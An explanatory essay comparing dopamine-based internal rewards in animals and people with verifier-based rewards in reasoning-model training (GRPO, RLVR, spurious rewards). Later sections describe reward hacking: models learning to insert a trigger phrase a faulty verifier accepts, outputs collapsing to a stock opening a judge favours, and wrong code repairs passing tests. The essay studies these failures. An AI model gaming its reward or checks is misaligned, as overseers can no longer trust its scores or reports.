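# Internal rewards for thinking in brains and external verifier rewards in reasoning models

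## Background: how a thought can be rewarded

In the study of learning, a reward is a signal that makes a learner more likely to repeat what it has just done. Familiar examples are food for an animal or points in a game, and the behaviour they strengthen is usually visible, such as a lever press. Rewards can also strengthen ways of thinking. A student who finds that sketching a diagram makes geometry problems easier will sketch more diagrams, and eventually picture them without paper. Engineers use a comparable process to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training makes these models more likely to repeat the steps that led to a good score.

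For most reasoning models, that score comes from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing it with an answer key. Brains get such outside feedback only occasionally. Much of the time they rely on signals they compute themselves, such as confidence or the sense of having made a mistake. Since 2025, many researchers have also trained language models on signals the models compute themselves. Comparing brains and models requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the theory of how learners improve by trial, error and reward.

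### Learning from reward

At each moment a learner is in some state, takes an action and may receive a reward, which the theory treats as a single number. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each available action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected reward, which is the average reward the learner would collect by keeping to that policy. Suppose a rat has two levers, and the left one delivers a food pellet on 80% of presses and the right one on 20%. If the rat presses both equally often, it earns an average of 0.5 pellets per press. If it shifts to pressing the left lever 90% of the time, its expected reward rises to 0.74 pellets per press.

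One standard way to produce that shift is the policy gradient. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it applies to language models. The learner tries an action, receives a reward, and changes the action's probability in proportion to the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward in that state. The action becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting the baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average direction of learning.

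Animals also seem to learn from a difference. The reward prediction error is

δ = *r* − *V*

where *r* is the reward received and *V* the reward predicted. Many dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that release the chemical messenger dopamine, signal this quantity. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, describes how they fire in a short burst when a reward is better than predicted, drop below their usual rate when it is worse, and do not respond when it arrives exactly as predicted. The same drop of juice can therefore excite these cells in a monkey that expected little and inhibit them in a monkey that expected a lot.

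The learner also uses the error to correct its prediction. Suppose *V* starts at 0, a reward of 1 arrives on every trial, and the learner moves its prediction halfway toward the reward each time. The errors are then 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, approaching 0 as the learner comes to expect the reward and has less left to learn from it. Dopamine neurons respond to cues that predict a reward as well as to the reward, so the dopamine signal can arrive well before the reward does.

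The evidence for this account is strong but has known gaps. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, note that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in the monkey experiments behind the landmark 1997 paper fitted the pattern. Steinberg and colleagues later ran a causal test. An animal that already knows that one cue predicts food normally learns nothing about a second cue added to the first, because the food is no surprise. When the researchers used light to stimulate rats' dopamine neurons during such training, the rats did learn about the second cue. But the simple formula cannot explain why dopamine release also ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, or why dopamine supports some learning in which no reward occurs. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving to a much-revised theory or a different one. The behavioural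 finding is better established. Schultz reports that monkeys and rodents repeat actions that excite their dopamine neurons, and that rodents avoid places where experimenters inhibit those neurons.

### Thoughts as actions

Under these definitions, an action need not be a movement. A mental action changes the learner's own state, which affects what the learner does next. It does not directly change the outside world, as Pezzulo (2018) points out in a commentary on Thomas Metzinger's paper *The Problem of Mental Action*. One example is putting something into working memory, the small, short-lived store that holds a carried digit while a person finishes a sum.

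The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keeps such items active. The basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that also help select movements, control access to it. Soni and Frank (2025) simulate this arrangement in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*. Each memory slot in their network has its own basal ganglia circuit, with "Go" and "NoGo" cells. When Go activity outweighs NoGo activity, a gate opens and the current input enters the slot; otherwise the slot keeps what it had. Other gates control which stored item influences the response. The network's tendencies to store, ignore or retrieve in a given situation make up a gating policy, which is a policy in the sense defined above.

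Dopamine trains that policy. In the simulated task, the network receives a series of coloured bars at different angles, then a single angle, and has to reproduce the colour that went with it. The reward is larger when the reproduced colour is closer to the correct one. If the reward is higher than predicted, a dopamine burst strengthens the Go connections behind the network's recent gating choices. If it is lower, a dip in dopamine strengthens the NoGo connections. Because the decision to store a colour comes several steps before the reward, recently active connections carry a temporary tag that marks them for change. The network learns to repeat the gating choices that led to reward. *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing* states the general principle that the basal ganglia learn what to remember through the same mechanism they use to learn which actions bring reward.

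*Learning to use working memory* presents a model of rats in a maze that learns "memory actions" as well as turns. Most of the memory actions come early in a trial, so an error at the end changes them less than it changes the final turn. When the rule reversed, the model's turns adapted quickly while its memory actions stayed mostly the same, which accounts for the real rats' faster learning of the reversed rule.

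Two studies bear on whether these models hold for people. In *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021) recorded electrical brain activity while volunteers updated a memory, consulted one of two stored items and pressed a button. Switching at any of these three steps slowed responses and produced its own pattern of electrical activity, as expected if the gates for memory and movement work alike. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) gave 100 people drugs that act on dopamine while they learned which button went with which picture. Methylphenidate, which amplifies dopamine signalling, raised accuracy. Sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, lowered it, and in the fitted model this loss came from weaker use of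 working memory.

In *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI*, Trutti, Sjoerds and colleagues (2025) used a scanning method tuned to deep brain structures. They found no activity in the striatum, the input stage of the basal ganglia, when the memory gate opened. The gating model predicts activity there, and an earlier study by Nir-Cohen and colleagues had found it. The striatum and the dopamine-producing midbrain did become active when new content replaced old. So dopamine probably helps rewrite memory, but the striatum's role in opening the gate is less certain. None of the three human studies measured dopamine release while a person was learning what to remember, so the evidence that dopamine reinforces particular thoughts in people remains indirect.

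### A chain of thought as a series of choices

A language model's choices can be observed directly. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes this process in the usual reinforcement learning terms, in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes only at the end. The policy is the next-token probabilities. Only the draw is random because, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains, the next state is just the old text plus the new token.

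A chain of thought is the sequence of tokens a model writes before its answer. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. A chain of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has about a 0.6% chance of appearing. If each token's probability rises to 0.97, the chance is 4.8%, eight times as high. The text need not be good reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against judging a model by how many intermediate tokens it writes, and says the main difficulty of training is that one final reward has to supervise all of them. The rats' early memory actions pose the same difficulty.

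A widely used way to turn that final reward into an update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, needed a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward. The advantage of each answer is

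*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

where *r* is the answer's reward, *m* the mean reward of the group and *s* the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. In the basic version, every token in the answer receives the same advantage.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8) = 0.433. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 for each right answer and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Because all tokens in an answer share its advantage, this includes any false steps in the right answers and any sound steps in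 the wrong ones.

The exact figures depend on choices in the software, and *OR Else* (2026) lists the convention for the standard deviation as one of them. Averaging over seven instead of eight, as statisticians often do for samples, would give +1.62 and −0.54. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes which questions count most. If only one of the eight answers had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65; with four right, each right answer would have had an advantage of +1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions among later refinements, leaves out this division, so the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25. When all eight answers earn the same reward, every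 advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

The numerator of the GRPO formula has the same form as the reward prediction error, with the group mean in place of the prediction. If a model answers a question correctly in seven of eight attempts, each correct answer gets an advantage of only +0.38, much as a reward that an animal largely expects produces a weak dopamine burst.

This scheme can change how a model reasons. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied GRPO to a base model, sampling 16 answers per question. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had marked off its reasoning in the required format, but not on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought grew longer and included more checking and more alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had given the model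 no examples of either at this stage.

### Being right and being sure

A reward for correctness alone does not depend on the learner's confidence, which is the probability the learner assigns to being right. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as a careful derivation. People can state their confidence, and researchers can ask a language model for a percentage or calculate one from its token probabilities.

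Calibration is how closely stated or implied confidence matches the actual rate of being right. With perfect calibration, 70% of answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds the rate of being right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. In the invented example below, three learners each answer 50 algebra questions and 50 geometry questions. Each gets 45 right in algebra and 15 in geometry, or 60% overall.

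| Learner | Confidence in algebra (90% right) | Confidence in geometry (30% right) | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.50 |
| B | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0 points | 0.81 |
| C | 100% | 80% | 90% | 30 points | 0.81 |

The last column is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.50 means that confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right. Learner A is calibrated over the whole test, though underconfident in algebra and overconfident in geometry, and its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to check. Learner C is badly overconfident but ranks its answers as well as B does, and anyone who knew C's pattern of overconfidence could correct for it. A change in training could therefore damage calibration and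 leave discrimination intact, or the reverse.

Both properties are harder to maintain when a learner's own judgement supplies the reward. Some animals learn this way. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and practises until he can copy it, with no outside reward for a good rendition. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, modelled a brain circuit that could compute a score from the mismatch between the remembered song and the bird's own voice, and this signal was enough to train a simple artificial learner to reproduce real songs. The finch scores himself, but he does so against another bird's song. A person who treats a feeling of confidence as feedback may have no such reference, and the same may be true of a language model whose reward is its own certainty. The GRPO formula works with any number as *r*. In *DeepSeekMath* the number came from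 a separate scoring network, and in *DeepSeek-R1* it came from a check of the final answer. It could also come from the learner itself, which raises the question of what would then happen to the learner's accuracy and confidence.

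## What makes a reward internal or external

If an internal reward is one that the learner computes inside itself, then all of an animal's rewards are internal. When a hungry rat presses a lever and eats a food pellet, the pellet comes from outside, but the rat's own nervous system registers the taste and produces the dopamine burst that strengthens the lever press. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes rewards, which are objects or events, from reward signals, which the brain produces. A reward's effect also depends on the animal's condition. In an experiment that Barto describes, rats learned to run down an alley for food while hungry, and they immediately ran more slowly when tested after they were no longer short of food.

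Reinforcement learning theory treats reward as coming from the environment. Its usual diagram shows an agent that acts and an environment containing a "critic" that scores the actions. Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, keep this diagram but warn against equating the agent with a whole animal. The agent is only the part of the animal that learns from reward, so the critic can be inside the animal's head and still be outside the agent.

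Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, use the rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. They always place the reward computation in the environment because it defines the task, and an agent that could alter it at will could make any behaviour a success. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, an essay that quotes this passage, objects that a reward wholly intrinsic to the agent breaks the rule. The objection has little force against the rat, which cannot decide to find sawdust delicious, but more against a language model whose reward is its own certainty, since the same weights produce both the answer and the score.

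Psychologists use similar words for a different distinction. Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsic motivation means doing it for a prize, a grade or a salary. This distinction is about why someone does something, and the brain computes a reward signal in either case. Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, on evolutionary grounds, that reward signals lie along a continuum from intrinsic to extrinsic and that no definite feature separates them.

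### Two tests

Two tests help classify a reward as internal or external. The location test is whether the learner computes the reward from its own states or outputs. The standard test is whether training can change the standard the learner is judged by. A reward is internal if the learner computes it without being told whether it was right, and external if it depends on something that training cannot change. Some rewards fit both definitions, so their location and standard must be given separately.

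For a language model, the standard test has a practical form. Keep one written answer and score it twice, before and after training. If training alone can change the score, the standard can shift. With an answer key, the reward for an answer *y* to a question *x* is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if *y* ends in the reference answer, and 0 otherwise

and nothing in the formula depends on the model. With a majority vote, the reward is

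*r*(*x*, *y*, θ) = 1 if *y* ends in the answer that a model with weights θ gives most often, and 0 otherwise

and training changes θ. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gets 12 five times and 15 three times. A solution that ends in 15 earns 0. If training on other questions later tips the model toward 15, the identical solution earns 1.

The test applies to the reward *r*, before any baseline is subtracted. In GRPO, a rising group average shrinks a correct answer's advantage, but it doesn't change which answer is right.

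The table applies both tests to seven sources of reward for a language model.

| Source of the reward | Where the computation happens | Can the learner's training shift the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Outside the learner | No |
| Proof checker | Outside the learner | No |
| Learned reward model | In a second network | Not while that network's weights stay fixed |
| Majority vote | Inside the learner | Yes |
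| Frozen copy of the learner | In a copy that training does not update | No |
| Next-token prediction on human text | Inside the learner | No |
| Self-verification | Inside the learner | Partly |

The reference answer and the proof checker are the simplest cases. An answer key may contain mistakes, but training the model does not add any. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about proof checkers such as Lean, which remain equally reliable as the model produces harder proofs.

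A learned reward model is a network that engineers train, often on people's ratings, to predict how good an answer is. While its weights stay fixed, the learner's training cannot change how it scores a given answer. Engineers may later retrain it on ratings of the learner's newer answers, in which case the raters' judgments change the scoring standard. But if the learner and the reward model share weights, every update to the learner can also change the scoring.

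A frozen copy of the learner is harder to classify as internal or external. It starts out identical to the learner, so it adds no new information about which answers are right. As training changes the learner, the copy keeps scoring answers as the original model would have, so its standard stays fixed. That standard can still be poor, and training may lead the learner to answers that the copy overrates.

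In next-token prediction, the task on which language models do most of their early learning, the model does well if it gave a high probability to the token that came next. The probability is the model's own, but a person wrote the token, and training cannot change it. The text shows which word the person wrote, but not whether the statement was true. He and colleagues list several methods that turn this task into reinforcement learning. In one, a chain of thought earns a reward based on how much it helps the model predict the next token.

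He et al. divide rewards that need no human labels into intrinsic and external ones. They class majority votes and measures of certainty as intrinsic, and prediction of existing text as external. They also class self-verification as external, even though the model judges its own answers, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, combining given numbers into a target number may take a long search, but confirming a proposed combination takes only simple arithmetic. The external label therefore follows the standard test, because the rules of the puzzle decide what is correct. The label is safe only as far as the model applies those rules correctly, since training a model that both solves and judges can also change how it judges.

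### A young finch and its tutor

A young zebra finch, like a model that learns by next-token prediction, computes his own score against a standard from outside. His standard is the tutor's song, which he has usually memorised by about 35 days of age. He produces recognisable but variable syllables from about day 40 and settles on a final song at around day 90. He can do most of this practice without the tutor.

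The comparison between the bird's voice and his memory probably involves an auditory area that sends fibres to the dopamine-producing midbrain. In *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014) damaged this area in 17 young finches that had heard their tutors but had not yet begun to imitate them. As adults, these birds copied their tutors less well than undamaged birds, although the general acoustic features of their songs were normal. Damage to a neighbouring area in seven other birds caused no significant deficit.

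Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, recorded the midbrain neurons during singing. A computer played a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over one syllable, a little under half the times the bird sang it, so that he seemed to hear himself make a mistake. Of 125 neurons in 26 birds, 17 responded to these errors, including 13 of the 14 that the researchers could trace to Area X, the part of the basal ganglia that birds need for song learning. On average, these 17 neurons cut their firing by 75% after a distorted syllable and raised it by 77% when a distortion could have come but did not.

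The distortion affected the neurons only when it was a fault in the bird's own singing. To rule out the possibility that the sound was simply unpleasant, the researchers played distorted and normal recordings of each bird's song while he was silent, and the neurons responded to both alike.

In another experiment with ten birds, the computer distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. Firing rose by 67% when the birds heard the first syllable undistorted, and by 22% when they heard the second undistorted. Birds evidently judge a syllable partly against what they expect to hear, so the signal behaves like a reward prediction error.

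Those experiments used artificial errors in adult birds. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) followed six young males as they learned to sing. They isolated the birds at about 47 days of age and used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine release in Area X from day 61 to day 100. They scored each rendition of a syllable by how close it came to the bird's eventual adult version, relative to his previous 11 renditions. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Over the next several hundred renditions, the song tended to change in the direction associated with high dopamine.

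This measure of quality is circular. If dopamine steers the song, it will have led the bird to his adult song whatever standard he was using. A separate analysis connects the signal to the tutor more directly. When a bird was incorporating a feature of the tutor's syllable into his own, renditions with the feature came with more dopamine than renditions without it. By then the bird had been away from his tutor for about two weeks or longer, so the standard must have come from memory.

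Kasdin and colleagues did not manipulate dopamine, so their results cannot establish that it causes the learning. Other experiments provide stronger evidence that it does. In *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning*, Qi (2024) blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the song region of young finches. The birds sang as much as before but learned more slowly. In *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) found that song learning also requires acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, but that only dopamine varied with the quality of individual renditions.

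Adult birds also use dopamine to correct their songs. Saravanan, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds*, fitted Bengalese finches with headphones that shifted the pitch at which they heard their own voices by a semitone for 14 days. Birds with depleted dopamine connections in Area X were much worse at adjusting their singing to the shift. They also drifted to a lower pitch when there was no shift to correct, which suggests that dopamine affects song production as well as learning from errors. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (2026) reports that dopamine in adult finches peaks near the start of each repeated song phrase, so only part of the dopamine signal evaluates the song.

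The part that does evaluate the song combines a fixed standard, the tutor's song, with a changing expectation based on the bird's recent performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rendition scores 0.6 for its match to the tutor's song. If the bird's recent average is 0.5, the prediction error is +0.1 and dopamine rises. A few weeks later, when his average has reached 0.8, an identical rendition still scores 0.6, but the error is −0.2 and dopamine falls. Practice has changed only the baseline, which works like the group average in GRPO.

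### How cancelling a song can produce an error signal

These experiments leave open how a bird's brain builds an error detector for a song that it has to learn. Gong and colleagues propose that a single circuit both memorises the song and detects errors. In their model, an auditory region receives one input carrying the sound the bird hears and another from HVC, a premotor area whose cells fire in a fixed sequence that marks the current position in the song.

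While the young bird listens to his tutor, connections in the region change so that it responds less to the song. In the version of the model that best fits the data, the changes occur between excitatory and inhibitory cells. These connections strengthen when the cells they join are active together. The circuit thus learns to use inhibition to cancel the sound it normally receives at each point in the song. Noise-cancelling headphones work in a broadly similar way, by generating a signal opposite to the unwanted sound.

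After this learning, the tutor's song causes little activity. When the bird sings, the premotor input triggers the same pattern of inhibition. Wherever his voice differs from the tutor's song, the cancellation is incomplete, and the remaining activity is the error signal. When Gong and colleagues added white noise to a syllable, the simulated activity rose. When they removed the sound, as if the bird were deaf, the simulated cells weakly signalled the inverse of the tutor's song, as expected when the inhibition has nothing to cancel.

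The researchers then used this error signal to train a simple simulated singer. For each syllable *s*, the singer mixes basic sound patterns in proportions *a*, which vary at random around an average μ(*s*). The reward is the circuit's average activity *e* with a minus sign, so a smaller error means a larger reward. After each syllable, three calculations follow:

δ = −*ce* − *V*(*s*)

μ(*s*) ← μ(*s*) + αδ(*a* − μ(*s*))

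*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + αδ

Here δ is the reward prediction error, *V*(*s*) is the expected reward for the syllable, α is the speed of learning and *c* is a scaling constant. The average moves toward variations that produce less error than expected and away from those that produce more. Learning levelled off within 2,500 trials. All the syllables came to match the tutor's with three of the four circuit designs the researchers tried, but only some did with the fourth.

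The simulation shows that such a signal can be enough for learning, but in a much easier task than the bird's. The simulated singer mixed ready-made sound patterns and did not have to control a vocal organ. Gong and colleagues also imposed the fixed standard themselves, by switching off the circuit's learning before they tested its responses to errors. If the same learning rule stayed active during practice, the circuit would probably begin to cancel whatever the bird usually sang, including his mistakes, and the error signal would shrink without any improvement in the song. For the finch's self-evaluation to work as the model describes, the cancelling circuit has to stop learning, or at least learn much more slowly, once the bird has memorised his tutor's song.

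### The brain's response to its own mistakes

People also register some errors before anyone points them out. In a typical experiment, a volunteer must quickly press a button to report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows on either side. Sometimes the volunteer presses the wrong button and knows it at once. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage, the error-related negativity, which peaks about 100 milliseconds after the mistake. This signal does not depend on feedback from the experimenter. Gadagkar and colleagues note that a similar response accompanies errors in musical performance and speech, and suggest that it may be related to dopamine activity.

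*Neural markers of errors as endophenotypes in neuropsychiatric disorders* (Manoach and Agam, 2013) reviews the evidence. The response has much the same form whether a person makes the mistake with a finger, a foot or the eyes. It is larger when the instructions stress accuracy over speed, when a mistake has worse consequences and when mistakes are rare. It occurs even when people do not notice the error. A later positive voltage, about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the mistake, appears only when they notice it.

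Holroyd and Coles proposed a dopamine account of the error-related negativity in 2002. According to Manoach and Agam's summary, the striatum detects a mismatch between the response a person intended and the one they made, and dopamine release then dips. The dip frees cells in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, from inhibition, and these cells generate the voltage on the scalp. The same dip serves as a training signal that makes the wrong response less likely next time. On this account, the error-related negativity is a measurable effect of an internal reward signal much like the one in the finch.

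The account is plausible but contested. Scalp electrodes do not measure dopamine, and researchers disagree about which brain region produces the voltage. Many studies have traced it to the dorsal anterior cingulate, but Agam and colleagues combined electrical and magnetic recordings and traced it to the posterior cingulate. When the same people did the same task in a brain scanner, error-related activity appeared in the dorsal anterior cingulate, clearly separate from the source of the voltage. Manoach and Agam suggest that the posterior region detects the error and passes the information forward, which would mean the dopamine dip and the scalp voltage are not directly linked. A rival theory, conflict monitoring, explains the voltage without a reward signal, attributing it to competition between the wrong response, already under way, and the correct one, which is still building up.

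Whichever explanation is right, the volunteer's brain detects the error itself, using the experimenter's rule as the volunteer understood it. Someone who misheard the instructions and carefully follows the wrong rule makes the response he or she intended. On the dopamine account, there is then no mismatch to detect, and the volunteer will keep making the mistake until someone else points it out.

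## What an external verifier supplies and what it leaves out

Reasoning models usually have a verifier to point out their mistakes, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses its verdicts as the reward.

In each round of RLVR, the model writes several responses to the same question, each with a chain of thought followed by a final answer in a set place, such as a box. A program extracts each final answer, compares it with a reference, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO or a similar method then reinforces the correct responses, including all their reasoning, which the program never examined.

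*DeepSeek-R1* made this method famous in January 2025. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so rules scored about 5.3 million answers. For programming problems, the verifier ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted.

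The first model trained this way, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, which didn't lower its reward as long as the answer was right. For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for using one language, although this slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer use risked reward hacking.

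According to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), rewards for correct final answers took models from poor results to near the maximum score in competitions such as AIME within a year. Developers have also changed the verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and describes systems that consult a small language model whenever a rule-based checker rejects an answer. It also describes the spread of RLVR from mathematics and code to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where checking is harder.

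### Why checking can be easier than solving

An answer key works only if someone has already solved the problem, but other checks don't need a known solution. For example, suppose a puzzle asks for 47 using 3, 8, 12 and 25 once each. There are 24 orders for the numbers, 64 choices of basic operations and five ways to place the brackets, which makes 7,680 expressions, many of them equivalent. Checking the solution (12 − 3) × 8 − 25 takes only three operations.

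Unit tests apply the same idea to programs. A verifier can test a sorting program by running it on the list 3, 1, 2 and checking that the output is 1, 2, 3. But a program that always prints 1, 2, 3 would also pass. Realistic tests have similar gaps. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found incorrect repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems.

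Lean, a language for formal mathematics, allows a stricter check. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps or from axioms under fixed rules. This check is routine even if the proof took years to find. But the kernel checks only the statement that someone wrote in Lean. If the translation from ordinary mathematics drops a condition, a valid proof may establish something trivial. An audit of five collections of formal problems reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were empty and statements that nobody could prove.

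### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Most verifiers other than proof checkers check only the result. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The answer is correct, but the method is invalid, since crossing out the threes in 13/39 would give 1/9 instead of 1/3. A verifier that compares final answers gives the 16/64 derivation full reward, and training makes the crossing-out more likely. Over many questions, a bad method usually receives less reward than a good one because it fails more often, but the reward doesn't show which correct answers came from a bad method.

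Multiple-choice questions produce many such cases. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a group of eight guesses contains two right answers on average. GRPO gives each of these the same advantage as it would if the answer had come from sound reasoning. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) notes that adding options makes a correct guess less likely. Plausible wrong options also help, because faulty reasoning tends to lead to them and then receives no reward.

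Shao, Luo and colleagues report that models trained with rewards for correct final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and marked flawed proofs as valid. A right-or-wrong reward also doesn't account for the model's confidence, which matters for calibration.

Process reward models are meant to fix the first problem by scoring each step of the reasoning. Some learn from people's ratings of individual steps. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes others that learn from automatic estimates based on how often a step leads to a right answer. These scorers can reward style instead of logic. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 43% of the reward a model had gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers.

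### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can also misjudge the final answer, either by rewarding a wrong one (a false positive) or by failing to reward a right one (a false negative). In the earlier GRPO example, two of the eight answers were right, and each had an advantage of +1.73. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, three of the eight earn a reward, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. All three accepted answers then get an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = +1.29. Training now reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones, and reinforces the right ones less than before.

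The long-run effect depends on whether the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, at random. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The difference is

*J* = 1 − *p* − *n* = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7

where *p* is the false-positive rate and *n* the false-negative rate. With a perfect verifier, *J* is 1. Smaller positive values slow learning without changing its direction. At zero the reward carries no information, and below zero training favours wrong answers.

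Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers *J* to 0.2. One of Alibaba's Qwen models still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. But one of Meta's Llama models collapsed when they reversed the rewards on only 30% of questions, which *J* alone does not predict.

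Errors that the model can trigger are more dangerous. Suppose a verifier judges answers correctly, except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. The phrase appears in 1% of the model's answers, all of them wrong, and 60% of the other answers are right. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.604 and accuracy is 59.4%, so the fault is hard to notice. But answers with the phrase always earn 1, while other answers earn 0.6 on average, so training makes the phrase more common. By the time it appears in 90% of answers, the average reward is 0.96 and accuracy is 6%.

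Egashira and colleagues produced this kind of failure deliberately. When their verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because solving the problem earned more reward. Similar failures occur even when nobody deliberately adds a fault. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, a language model acting as judge tended to accept stock openings, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

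Different verifiers tend to make different errors. In one comparison on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers, often because of an unexpected format. It accepted no wrong answers, so a model could not have earned rewards for them. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The value of *J* was 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge.

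Wrong reference answers are another source of error. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong ones. Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science, but on graph problems they deteriorated at 50%, as Llama did. Gupta and Joshi summarise a study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that training entirely on such wrong answers lowered scores by only 9.8 points on average across five mathematics tests, compared with training on correct answers. Much of the improvement apparently did not depend on the verifier being right.

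### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
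| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about the problems, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The effect was largely specific to Qwen models. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed about the same or got worse with random or incorrect rewards.

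Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had a habit of writing Python code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to about 95%. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" produced much of the gain without training, raising accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening cut the accuracy of one Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model had no useful habit of this kind.

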